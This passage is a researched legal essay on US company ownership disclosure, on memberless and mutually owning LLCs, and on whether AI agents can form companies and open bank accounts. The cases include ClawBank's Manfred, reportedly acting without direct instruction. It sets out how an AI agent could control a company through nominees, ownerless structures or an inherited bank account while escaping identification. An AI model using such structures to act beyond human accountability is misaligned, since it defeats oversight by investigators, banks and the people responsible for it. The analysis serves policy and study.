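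Business groups had asked for the purge in the *Joint Trades CTA Letter* (2026), urging Bessent to act immediately so that nobody could misuse or leak the data. The flaw in the Companies House website shows that this worry is reasonable. But the Act tells FinCEN to keep ownership information about each reporting company for at least five years after the company ends, as the blogger davidlopezkurtz pointed out in *Shall Be Maintained*. The Treasury could answer that an exempt company is no longer a reporting company, though this would let it avoid the requirement simply by changing the definition.

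On 27 October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in the federal court in Oregon. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) announced the case in Eugene. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), the states argue that FinCEN broke the Act, skipped required steps, gave no reasonable explanation and failed to consult the other two departments properly. They also argue that the Constitution requires the executive to carry out the laws Congress passes.

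The states suing include Delaware and Nevada, but not Wyoming. Formation agents in Delaware and Nevada were nonetheless among the most willing to sell Findley and colleagues an untraceable company.

The states want the court to strike down both the interim and final rules and to stop the deletion while the case proceeds. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that the suit changes nobody's duties for now, and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting. The deletion is the more urgent issue. A court could restore the duty to report at any time, but if the old records were gone, millions of companies would have to file again, and investigators would no longer have FinCEN's record of who owned them in 2024.

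Congress could settle the matter either way. Before the final rule came out, the House Financial Services Committee was due to consider a bill to repeal the Act, according to Leddy's *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*. Without a repeal, the "permanent" exemption has no expiry date, but a later Treasury Secretary could reverse it by making another rule.

### What still applies

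Some states have ownership rules, but these don't make up for the narrowing of the federal Act. New York's LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Wyrick Robbins' *The Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) explains that the New York law borrows many of its definitions from the federal Act, including that of a reporting company. It therefore narrowed when the Treasury narrowed the federal definition, and Pillsbury's *CTA Update* (2026) describes its scope as more limited than the state first intended. It appears to cover only LLCs formed abroad and registered in New York, so an LLC formed in New York would have nothing to file. Jean-Newman's *FinCEN Permanently Ends BOI Reporting for U.S. Companies* (2026) counts only a handful of states with ownership requirements in force.

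Formation agents have no general federal duty to find out who their customers are. American anti-money-laundering law requires customer checks by "financial institutions", a category that includes banks, casinos and dealers in precious metals but not businesses that form companies. The proposed ENABLERS Act would have added them. The House passed a version in 2022, but the Senate left it out of that year's defence bill. In 2016, the FATF had already given the United States its lowest grade for this gap.

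Agents must still obey the criminal law, and sanctions law forbids them to deal with people on the Treasury's sanctions lists. But an agent who never asks for a customer's name is unlikely to notice that the customer is on a list. Some states add small duties. Delaware, for example, requires each company to give its registered agent the name of a human being who can receive messages for it, but that person can be an employee or a hired representative and need not own any of the company.

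The Corporate Transparency Act never required agents to check their customers. The company had to report its owners, and an agent's employee who filed the papers had to report only herself. So an American agent who offered Lennart Andersson a company without asking for identification would not have broken any federal rule on customer checks in 2011, in 2024 or today. In 2024, however, Andersson would have committed an offence if he had not sent FinCEN a passport.

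### A US company with no human owner

The original Act would not have been much better for finding an AI agent behind a company, because it defined a beneficial owner as an "individual". PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings cutting 9bn a year in compliance costs* (2026) notes that this means a natural person.

Suppose an ownerless AI agent took over from Elena and emailed instructions to Karim, while Ruth kept the membership in her name. Ruth would probably count as the owner of the whole company, and Karim would have substantial control as its manager. Neither could use the exclusion for nominees, because it covers only people who act for another individual. Plover Lane would have to report both, and the report would be true and complete without mentioning the agent that made the decisions.

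If the company had no members, nobody would have met the ownership test. The same is true of a company with five equal owners, since none of them reaches 25 per cent. The company would still have had to report Karim under the control test. The Act would have been difficult to apply only if the company had no human manager either. FinCEN expected every reporting company to have at least one individual in substantial control, so it made no provision for a company without one. Such a company could have argued that it had to identify each beneficial owner and had none, so an empty list was accurate. No court had to consider that argument.

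A company with no people in it would also have been hard to punish for failing to report. FinCEN relied on companies to report themselves, and the threat of prison would not have deterred software. FinCEN could have fined the company if it noticed the missing report and could find money to collect.

The Treasury's exemption therefore removes little that would have revealed an AI agent directly, but it removes a record of the people around the agent. In 2024 anyone who lent their name to such a company, as its owner or manager, had to put a passport on file with a federal agency. An investigator who searched for Karim could have found every other company that had reported him, and asked him who was sending the emails. The applicant's entry would have led the investigator to whoever had filed the papers. If the AI agent had acquired an old shelf company through Ruth, the sale would have required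 a report within a month.

The threat of prison might also have deterred some of the people an AI agent would need to recruit. It probably would not have stopped someone like Lu Zhang, who signed whatever a formation agent gave her. A more careful recruit might have hesitated to send the federal government a copy of their passport, but under the new rule American companies no longer have to provide one.

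The change matters more for hidden human owners than for ownerless AI agents. A truthful report would have named Elena, and she could have gone to prison for a false one. With an ownerless agent there was never such a name to report, so the Treasury has given up much less. But the rule affects which company such an agent, or a person helping it, would choose. A Wyoming LLC reports nobody to FinCEN, while a British Virgin Islands company registered in Wyoming still has to name any foreigner who owns a quarter of it or controls it.

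## Can a company exist with no human owner or manager?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued for more than a decade that American law already allows a company with no human owner or manager. He first made the case in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). Under his proposal, an LLC would continue without any members, and a computer program would control its actions. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, though some accept a variation in which two LLCs own each other. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement, and the lawyers debating them cite no case.

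The program would control what a legal person did without becoming one itself. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), Bayern describes this as basic legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it". He leaves aside constitutional rights such as free speech.

### An LLC with no members

Bayern started from Bitcoin, which lets a program receive and spend money without a bank. He imagined a program that ran a network of vending machines, paid people in bitcoin to install and restock them, and checked that they had done the work. The program could manage the business without a company, but it could not legally own a vending machine. Before Bitcoin existed, in 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described a corporation that had no owners because it had bought back all its own shares.

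*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) sets out four steps. Suppose Elena forms Plover Lane LLC in her own name this time, as its only member. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which a program decides how it acts. She transfers the computer that runs the program to the company, along with any rights she has in the software. Then she withdraws, leaving a company that has no members and owns the program that runs it.

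The program's decisions have legal effect because of the operating agreement. Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017), in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". Contracts already apply the principle on a small scale. If a lease raises the rent each year by the rate of inflation, landlord and tenant must both accept a number that neither chose. Plover Lane's operating agreement would go much further, and might commit the company to accept any tenant the program approved and pay any bill it authorised.

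The program could be as simple as one that brokers online storage, as long as a court could verify its decisions. It would also need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default.

### What happens when the last member leaves

Most of the argument is about Elena's withdrawal. Several states, including Wyoming, base their LLC law on a model text, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under its section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, so by default the program would have about three months before the LLC dissolved.

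Bayern thinks Elena can override the 90-day rule in advance through the operating agreement. Most provisions of the uniform act apply only if the operating agreement doesn't say otherwise. The exceptions, listed in section 110(c) of the 2006 version and section 105(c) of the 2013 version, include a court's power to dissolve an LLC because of illegality or oppression, but not the 90-day rule. An official comment on the 2013 version also treats the rule as a default. On this reading, the operating agreement could extend the 90 days indefinitely. Bayern conceded in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight.

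Under section 701(a)(4) of New York's LLC law, an LLC with no members dissolves unless somebody continues it within 180 days, or within another period that the operating agreement sets. Bayern relies on the freedom to set another period. But the exception exists to give the last member's legal representative time to take over, so a court could easily limit it to gaps between owners. Applying it to a company that was never meant to have another owner would be hard to justify.

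Even if Bayern is wrong about both statutes, Plover Lane would still exist on the ninety-first day. Dissolution begins a period called winding up, in which a company collects what it is owed, pays its debts and disposes of its property. It remains a legal person throughout and can still sue. Bayern points out that winding up can take years and that a program could manage it. The program might have time to sell the flat, but it would have a weak case for buying another, because a company in winding up is supposed to be finishing its business.

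### Scherer's objections

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, has been Bayern's most persistent critic. New York law defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Scherer took this to mean that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves.

Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for periods without members. If the definition allows six months without a member, a court can't rely on it to rule that six years is too long. He adds that the drafters of uniform acts have had a rule since 1953 against putting substantive requirements in definitions.

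Scherer also argued that the uniform act recognises only LLCs run by members or by managers, and that an LLC run by a program is neither. But the act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, even if it has no members. This answers Scherer's objection about the definition, but the act also says that the members manage a member-managed LLC. Bayern therefore needs the operating agreement to override that rule as well as the 90-day rule.

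Bayern draws some of his best evidence from shelf companies. Virginia's statute allows an LLC to be formed with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one. Minnesota's 90-day rule doesn't start to run until a first member has joined. The drafters of the uniform act debated what they called the "shelf LLC" and deliberately accommodated it. A formation agent in a state like Virginia could apparently keep an LLC in stock without even a nominee member.

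So legislators have clearly considered LLCs with no members. But a shelf company is expected to get an owner, and so is a family company whose last member has just died. None of the provisions Bayern cites was written for a company that would trade for years without an owner.

### Would a court refuse to allow it?

Scherer's broader claim was that judges would find the result absurd and refuse to enforce it, whatever the wording allowed. Bayern answers with an example in which a robot causes its memberless LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot is making the decisions. Bayern doubts that they could sue at all, since nobody has wronged them. He asks whether, if they could, the seller would get the house back and keep the money too. A business run this way might have made millions of sales before anyone challenged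 it.

The example is good evidence that a court would leave the sale alone, but the court could still decide that the LLC had dissolved. Somebody would then have to sell the house, pay the creditors and distribute the surplus. By default, the uniform act divides a surplus among members and former members, so Elena might receive money from a company she had meant to leave without an owner, unless the operating agreement directed it elsewhere. A creditor or the state would be more likely than the neighbours to bring a challenge, and either would have a clearer reason to be in court.

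History supports Bayern to some extent. Lawyers once regarded the single-owner company as a loophole, but the House of Lords recognised one in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), even though many people believed that Parliament had never intended to allow them. In 2018 Vermont let LLCs use blockchain technology for some or all of their governance. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) describes several states that changed their company law to accommodate businesses run entirely by computer code. A judge today would find it hard to call management by software absurd. A company run by software with no human owner is newer, and these precedents offer little guidance on it.

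### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's second method, which he explains in a footnote to *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), avoids the argument about membership. Elena forms Plover Lane LLC and Heron Lane LLC with identical operating agreements that put the program in charge. She makes each company a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each LLC now has one member, so the 90-day rule does not apply.

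This works in theory because a member need not be human. Section 102 of the uniform act defines a member as a person and counts companies as persons, and Delaware's LLC law does the same. Corporations face an extra obstacle in section 160(c) of Delaware's corporation law, which bars a subsidiary from voting the shares it owns in its parent. Otherwise, directors could use those votes to keep themselves in power. LLC statutes generally have no such rule, and Elena's two companies would not need to vote anyway.

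Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, finds Bayern's memberless LLC "questionable" but concludes in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the pair is probably possible in all or nearly all US states. Bayern also quotes a blog post in which Scherer saw nothing in the statutes that would obviously prevent "such a setup", and takes this as an admission that some workaround is workable in practice.

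Two LLCs that are each other's only member comply with the wording of the statutes more than with their likely purpose. If legislators wanted a human being behind every LLC, this arrangement defeats that aim as completely as an LLC with no members does. A court could reach that conclusion, but it would need to supply its own reason, because neither company would have broken any rule about members.

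Elena could also keep human members but take away their power. In Bayern's most elaborate version, an LLC pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and its operating agreement requires 990 of them to agree to any change. The founder then pays 20 members to refuse everything, when 11 refusals would be enough to block a change. Four friends who all favoured the project could do much the same by requiring a unanimous vote. A cruder option, which Bayern also mentions, is to form an LLC with no real member and write a false name on the papers, but that is fraud.

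Outsiders would struggle to detect any of these arrangements. The state does not collect operating agreements, so a challenger would have to learn that a program was in charge and then prove it.

### Why LoPucki thinks such companies are dangerous

Bayern sees little harm in allowing experiments, because a program can already do most of this with the help of one willing person. LoPucki thinks removing the human makes a company considerably more dangerous.

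He begins by arguing that a company gives a program a usable identity. A program on its own might extort bitcoin by encrypting people's files, but it could not then rent an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier, because those things require an identity. An invented person would work poorly because somebody would eventually expect to meet him, whereas a company can send a different employee to every meeting without arousing suspicion.

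LoPucki argues that a company with no human controller would also be harder to restrain. Even an unscrupulous owner will refuse to do some things, and the threat of prison deters him from others. A program may have no such limits. It can also copy itself into a new company within hours. LoPucki therefore expects these companies to have their greatest advantage over human competitors in crime.

He is right that nobody can imprison a program, but he gives too little weight to the people around it. The employees at those meetings, the nominees and the formation agent can all go to prison, and a court can seize the company's money. So there is still a case for deterrence, though it is weaker than with a human owner.

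LoPucki tested one part of his theory himself. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law lets a corporation do without a board if its founding certificate says so, although Bayern had assumed that a corporation, unlike an LLC, must have human directors. LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate saying that it had no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the filing, but that doesn't prove that a court would uphold the arrangement, and the company had a law professor, LoPucki himself, behind it.

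Gervais and Nay (2023) draw the opposite lesson from the same loophole. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, an essay in *Science*, they argue that putting AI agents inside companies could reduce bad behaviour by creating an entity that can be sued. They also propose training AI agents to follow the law. In a newspaper article, they wrote that some states allow an LLC with no human member, for example when all the partners have died. That is true, but such a company is again only between owners. Vanderbilt Law School, where Gervais teaches, goes further in *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon*, which treats the legal framework for zero-member LLCs as already in place, although the statutes are less settled than that.

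The two positions can both be right, because a company gives an injured customer a defendant, as Gervais and Nay want, and also gives the program the identity that worries LoPucki. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether the company has money a court can reach.

### Competition for company fees

LoPucki doubts that any one government could ban these companies effectively. A founder can form a company in one place and operate it in another, and under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place of formation governs how the company is run. A founder who dislikes one state's LLC law can therefore use another's, and Bayern agrees that a single permissive state would be enough.

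States also have a financial reason to be permissive. In 2005, fees and taxes from selling company charters made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A state that banned companies run by software would lose some of those sales to other states, and the companies would probably still exist.

LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 per cent chance of adopting a ban. A program with a copy of its company in each would keep one copy on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction did not adopt the ban would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But governments influence each other. The tax havens tightened their rules together after the FATF's first blacklist, and similar pressure could raise the chance of all ten adopting the ban above 35 per cent.

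His forecast for the United States has a mixed record. In 2018 he cited an estimate that a bill to make companies disclose their owners had a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act about three years later, which suggests that competition between states doesn't stop the federal government from acting. But the Treasury has since exempted nearly every company the Act covered, so his pessimism has proved more accurate than the estimate.

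The internal affairs doctrine also protects less than LoPucki sometimes implies. It covers how a company is governed, such as who may vote and who may manage. Any state can still prosecute a company for what it does in that state, and a bank can refuse it as a customer. A state ban on companies run by AI agents would have more effect if it covered doing business in the state as well as forming a company there.

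### Countries that require a human director

Section 155 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 partly prevents this by requiring every company to have at least one human director. The other directors may be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban corporate directors, but the ban had not taken effect by 2017, when Bayern, Burri and colleagues compared American, British, German and Swiss law. The table sets out the main rules as they described them.

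| Form of company | Owners or members | Human manager |
|---|---|---|
| US LLC under the uniform act | Dissolves after 90 days with none, unless the operating agreement can override this | Not required |
| British company | At least one shareholder | At least one director |
| British limited liability partnership | Two members, which may be companies | Not required |
| German GmbH | Can lose its last member, but on the prevailing view only temporarily | All directors |
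| Swiss stock corporation or GmbH | At least one besides the company itself | At least one director or managing officer |
| Swiss foundation | None | A board of trustees, normally three or more |

German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether a GmbH, roughly the German or Swiss equivalent of an LLC, can survive without members. One traditional objection is that such a company has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could now make them, but they acknowledge that German law would still require a human director.

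Daniel Häusermann, a Swiss company lawyer, responded to Bayern in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* (2016) and then worked on the joint paper. Neither of Bayern's routes works under Swiss law. A stock corporation may not own all its shares, either directly or through a subsidiary. It must also have a human director, who cannot delegate the duty of supervision. A director who left everything to a program might be liable for its decisions as if he had made them himself. Häusermann and his co-authors think somebody might still take the job if the shareholders promised to cover his losses, an indemnity that nominee directors already ask for.

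A Swiss foundation is a fund dedicated to a purpose, and it never has members. But every foundation of this kind has human trustees and a government supervisor, so it would be a poor way for an AI agent to avoid scrutiny. The purpose can be eccentric. A program that maintained a public archive would probably qualify, but one that operated only for its own sake might not, because a foundation has to benefit somebody.

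In Britain, the legal form most open to this is the limited liability partnership (LLP), which has no board. Two companies can be its only members and can agree that the LLP will act as a program decides. Bayern and colleagues also consider what would happen if both members left at once. A member who lets an LLP trade for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable for its debts, but if both have left, there is nobody to hold liable, and no rule dissolves the LLP automatically. The LLP would probably not last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and without members to sign its accounts it would eventually be struck off the register. Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over any of this.

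A program can make a company's decisions even where the law requires a human director. Karim could satisfy that rule by signing whatever the program sent him, although he would be breaching his duty to use independent judgement. The rule does ensure that investigators have a person to question and that a court has one to hold responsible, a guarantee that American LLC law doesn't provide.

### Who can buy a shelf company?

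In Bayern's examples, a human founder sets everything up and then leaves. An ownerless AI agent trying to buy a shelf company would have no founder to help it. More basically, it could not be the buyer, because a buyer must be able to own property.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, a program is an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot be a principal or an agent. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that only persons can fill either role. Michalski (2018) adds in *How to Sue a Robot* that a robot is property.

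Suppose that an AI agent emails a formation agent, chooses an LLC formed in 2019 and pays in cryptocurrency. If a business operates the AI agent, that business is the buyer, just as it would be if it had ordered through a website. If no one operates the AI agent, the formation agent may sign a transfer of the membership, but there is no one to receive it. Most likely, the transfer fails and the formation agent still owns the company. Putting an invented name on the form wouldn't help, because a fictitious person can't own an LLC.

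The purchase could succeed in two ways. A human could buy the company, and would then own it regardless of any promise to the AI agent. Or an existing company could buy it, since companies can own companies. If Plover Lane and Heron Lane were already under a program's control, either could buy a shelf company without a new human buyer. Bayern, quoted by LoPucki, has compared legal personhood to fire because anyone who has it can pass it on. But someone has to create the first company, and the law recognises only a person as able to do that.

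The formation agent could be that person. It could adopt an operating agreement that put the AI agent in charge, then withdraw its own nominee member, as Elena did. This would work only if Bayern's disputed reading of the statutes is correct. The formation agent would also have to understand that it was founding an ownerless company, not selling one, which seems unlikely for a firm that sells companies by email.

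### No owner, or an owner on paper

An AI agent that could not own a company might still control one that belonged to somebody else. This would be much easier to arrange than a company with no owner. The two arrangements differ in law, even if outsiders can't tell them apart.

If Ruth is the only member of Plover Lane and follows instructions from an AI agent, the company is an ordinary one. The arrangement doesn't depend on a creative reading of any statute, and no 90-day period is running. But Ruth really is the owner, so unless the operating agreement prevents it, she could dismiss Karim, sell the flat and keep the proceeds. When she held the membership for Elena, a declaration of trust let Elena take her to court. An AI agent can't enforce one. American law does allow trusts for the care of a pet, as Bayern notes, but the trustee holds the money, and a human has to complain if the trustee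 spends it on himself.

Ruth might even have a claim to the AI agent that gives her orders. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that property law can reassign abandoned things whose original owner can't be traced, for example to the owner of whatever they are attached to. Fagan thinks that AI systems able to copy and govern themselves will strain these rules. But if this agent ran on a computer that belonged to Ruth's company, Plover Lane, the company could at least argue that it owned the agent.

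A careful founder could reduce Ruth's power in advance. Under section 112(a) of the uniform act, an operating agreement can require that an outsider approve any amendment, or that some other condition be met first. Ruth would then own a company whose rules she couldn't change alone. She would still be a human owner whom a court could question, and in most cases she could ask a court to dissolve the company.

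Under the uniform act, Ruth would also stop being a member when she died. If nobody replaced her, Plover Lane would have no members, the 90-day period would begin, and a court might finally have to decide whether Bayern is right.

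## Could an AI agent without an owner open and keep a company bank account?

A company needs a bank account for most ordinary business, and an American bank will open one only after somebody names a human being. Before going to the bank, a new company has usually filed papers with a state and obtained a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The state, the IRS and the bank don't all ask for the same person to be named. In 2026 two start-ups, ClawBank and Meow, announced that AI agents could now complete all three steps. Whether those agents were ownerless depends on whose names were on the forms.

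### The state filing and the tax number

The state requires the least, only a registered agent and someone to submit the papers, and neither needs any stake in the company. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* assumes that a nominee may handle the state filing. It uses "nominee" more narrowly than company lawyers do, to mean someone with limited authority to act during the company's formation and little or no control over its assets. Jo, the registered agent of Plover Lane LLC, could file all the state papers herself.

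The IRS is stricter. A company needs an employer identification number (EIN) to open a bank account or run a payroll, and the application must name a "responsible party" who owns or effectively controls the company and manages its money and assets, directly or indirectly. This must be a person, not another company, unless the applicant is a government body. If several people qualify, the company chooses one. The application gives that person's name and either a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN).

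According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the rule took its present form on 13 May 2019, when the IRS stopped accepting applications that named an entity. *EIN Kleine Komplikation*, from the law firm Nossaman, says the IRS wants to prevent fraud and reduce the number of "zombie entities" that have no live person it can contact. A company run by software, with no person behind it, would fit that description.

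Nominees may not apply for an EIN, and a company that has listed one as its responsible party must correct the record. Elena is therefore the responsible party for Plover Lane as she first arranged it, because she controls the money through Karim, the nominee manager. If an AI agent took her place, the best candidate for responsible party would be Ruth, the former nominee member, who would now be the real owner. The IRS excludes people who are entitled to a company's property but have no authority over it, such as a child beneficiary. That exclusion should not cover Ruth, who would have the authority even if she never used it. A company with no members and no human manager would have nobody to name, so nobody could truthfully complete its application.

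An AI agent without an owner would probably also fail before it reached the bank. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* lists six documents that it says every bank needs, starting with the IRS letter that confirms the EIN.

### What the bank has to ask

American banks follow the customer due diligence rule that FinCEN issued in 2016, as do securities brokers, mutual funds and futures brokers. Its text, in eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, contains two tests.

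The ownership test covers "each individual, if any," who directly or indirectly owns 25 per cent or more of the company, through any contract, arrangement, understanding or relationship. At most four people can meet this test. The control test covers a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company. The rule's examples include a chief executive, a treasurer, the managing member of an LLC and anyone else who regularly does similar work.

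The words "if any" appear only in the ownership test, so the bank must identify somebody in charge even if nobody owns as much as a quarter of the company. According to the manual for American bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, this means identifying between one and five people for every company. One person can meet both tests. A bank agreement that the financial technology company Increase (2026) published in February requires information about the same people, and whoever opens the account must certify that the information is accurate.

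The table applies the rule to different versions of Plover Lane.

| Who is behind the company | Owners the bank should identify | Person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Elena owns and runs it | Elena | Elena |
| Ruth holds the membership for Elena, and Karim is manager | Elena | Karim |
| Ruth owns it, and Karim follows an AI agent | Ruth | Karim |
| It has no members, and Karim follows an AI agent | None | Karim |
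| It and another LLC own each other, and Karim manages both | None | Karim |
| It has no members and no human manager | None | Nobody qualifies |

When Findley and colleagues emailed banks around the world, many asked for a passport without saying whose. The American rule improves on this when a company has a hidden human owner, because the bank has to ask specifically about owners. Karim would have to name Elena or certify something false.

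The bank must verify the identities of the people the company names as its owners, using much the same procedures as for individual customers. But it can rely on the company's statement that they are the owners, unless it knows something that would reasonably cast doubt on it. The identity checks at Companies House don't establish who owns the company either.

When Karim follows an AI agent's instructions and Ruth owns the company, nobody has to lie to the bank, just as nobody would have had to lie to FinCEN under the original Corporate Transparency Act. One could argue that Karim doesn't really manage the company if he only forwards instructions, but he has the legal power to run it. I think most banks would accept him on that basis unless they learned about the arrangement, in which case they might question him at length.

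Lacking an owner does not necessarily prevent a company from opening an account. Banks already serve many nonprofit corporations, which have no shareholders, and the rule applies only the control test to them. A memberless LLC could similarly list no owner and name a human manager as the person in control, although a bank might well ask why a business had no owner, and it is free to turn the company away.

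A company with no human manager can't give the bank what the rule requires, because the bank must identify one individual under the control test. The original Act leaves room to argue that the list can be empty, but the bank rule doesn't. The rule is also written as though an "individual" opens the account on the company's behalf and certifies the information. It exempts a few kinds of credit, such as store cards and loans for postage or equipment, but not an ordinary account used to make and receive payments.

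### Recent changes to the bank rule

On 13 February 2026 FinCEN issued an order that relaxed the rule in practice, although as of June 2026 the rule's text had not been amended since September 2017. Banks previously had to identify a company's beneficial owners every time it opened an account. They now have to do so only when the company opens its first account with them, when they know facts that cast doubt on the ownership information they already have, or when their own risk procedures call for it.

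On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes two further changes, both carrying out an executive order on immigration and financial risk. One would let banks ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justified it. The other would stop banks from accepting an ITIN, even one that satisfied the IRS, in place of a Social Security number when identifying a beneficial owner. The FDIC (2026), the agency that insures American bank deposits, welcomed the proposal, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

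None of this changes the 25 per cent threshold or the need for a person in control. WilmerHale, a law firm, welcomes the end of repeated checks because they collect the same information from the same customer. That is true of most companies, but less so of one that has been sold since it opened its first account. Some American shelf companies used to be sold with a bank account already open. Banks must still update their records when they learn of a sale, but without the repeated checks they have one fewer routine chance to learn of it.

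### Keeping the account

An ownerless AI agent is more likely to be left with an account than to open one. Suppose Elena openly owns and runs the company Plover Lane, names herself to the bank as its owner, and lets an AI agent collect the rent and pay the bills. Everything on the bank's form was true when she signed it, but if she dies, the agent may keep paying bills from the account for some time.

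Her death would cast doubt on the bank's records, but somebody would have to tell the bank. The IRS also expects companies to report a new responsible party within 60 days. Krieg DeVault relays the IRS's warning that a company without a current responsible party on file may not receive notices of unpaid tax, so Plover Lane could end up owing tax without the agent or any person seeing a notice.

We can only guess how long this could last. Banks have to monitor accounts for suspicious transactions, but a monthly rent payment and a few household bills would not look odd. But Increase's agreement also lets the bank ask for more information from time to time, including to confirm the customer's identity. Plover Lane also owns a flat, so an heir or executor would probably arrive before the bank noticed anything. An agent running a business that no relative knew about might last longer.

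The agent would also have to keep its access to the account. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) reported in October that American banks were restricting outside AI agents over concerns about unauthorised payments, security and liability. The banks had in mind agents working for living customers, but a restriction on software would affect Elena's agent in the same way.

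### Manfred and ClawBank

The best-known supposed example of an AI system setting up a company for itself is Manfred, an agent from ClawBank, which sells financial services for AI agents. According to JBizNews, ClawBank announced on X on 1 May 2026 that Manfred had formed a company without any direct instruction to do so, and cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. Both names come from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*.

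*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post on the blog of the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, reports that Manfred applied for the EIN through the IRS website and had a number within seconds, then opened an FDIC-insured deposit account in the LLC's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. The news site CoinDesk also covered the announcement. Claw Times quotes a statement that ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, emailed to CoinDesk, saying that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had previously started and completed the formation of its own corporation.

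Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, dates the story to 12 April but also says that ClawBank made its statement on a Friday. Since 12 April was a Sunday, 1 May was a Friday, and the other accounts agree on May, the April date is almost certainly a mistake.

The date of the bank account is harder to settle. According to JBizNews, a manifesto published in Manfred's name in April said that the agent had a bank account before it registered the company. An account opened before Aineko LLC existed can't have belonged to it, so either the account was somebody else's or the manifesto was wrong. The manifesto also says that Manfred "liberated uploaded KGB lobsters and gave them jobs", so I wouldn't rely on it for much.

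All of these accounts go back to ClawBank, which had a commercial interest in the story. The same post on X announced that other agents using its services could now launch registered US companies. The story may still be true, since an agent that can fill in web forms could plausibly have done everything BlockEden.xyz describes.

A human may still have been involved. If the EIN is genuine, the application should have named a responsible party with their own taxpayer number, because the IRS requires one. BlockEden.xyz says the bank received the customer identification that federal law requires, and for an LLC this must identify at least one human. Getting an EIN from an online form in seconds doesn't show that the IRS accepted an AI system as an applicant, because no official would have had time to consider the question.

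BlockEden.xyz does not identify the responsible party. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says that Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor, but the blog post cites no document for this, and its summary says there was "no human in the financial loop". Conder is still the obvious candidate, because he developed the agent and comes from Kent, Ohio, and Aineko is an Ohio company. Without the application or the bank's form, though, this is an inference.

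Manfred was not ownerless. It had a developer who ran it, supplied the services it used and spoke to reporters about it, although ClawBank may well be right that nobody told it which form to fill in next. When two other ClawBank agents later did a deal over a logo, they were acting on a loose instruction from Conder, who told Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, that he had given them the single goal of finding another legal entity and buying or selling something.

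Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on 9 March that AI agents can't open bank accounts because they fail identity checks. Rentier Digital contrasts his remark with Manfred, but I don't think Manfred proved him wrong. The account was in the name of an LLC, and if the bank followed the rule, it checked a person's identity.

### Meow's human customers

Meow, a start-up in San Francisco, launched banking for AI agents on 8 April 2026 and added company formation by the end of May. Meow's own pages describe a more conventional service than the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*, which presented it as the end of banks' insistence on a human signature and reported that an agent could complete the identity checks from a single prompt.

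In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a user asks Anthropic's AI model Claude to set up a Delaware company. Before Claude files anything, the user gives a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie to Plaid, a separate company that verifies identities. Plaid tells Claude when the verification is complete, but doesn't pass on the documents. The author calls the identity check "the only human-touch step". Claude then files the papers in Delaware, applies for the EIN and prepares the bank application with no further prompts.

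The software did nearly all the work, but a human answered the one question about a person, and the agent that prepared the application never saw its customer's licence.

Meow's *The One-Prompt Business* describes the process before agents could form companies. The customer set up the LLC through an ordinary online service and typically waited one to two weeks for an EIN. The agent then sent the customer a link to the identity check. Once the customer had completed it and reviewed the agent's permissions, the agent could view the account and request payments. According to Meow's *Why Every Bank Account Will Be Opened by an AI Agent*, agents can't move money on their own by default, and each payment request goes back to the customer. The Miami Herald also reports that transfers are limited and that the account numbers are hidden from the agent.

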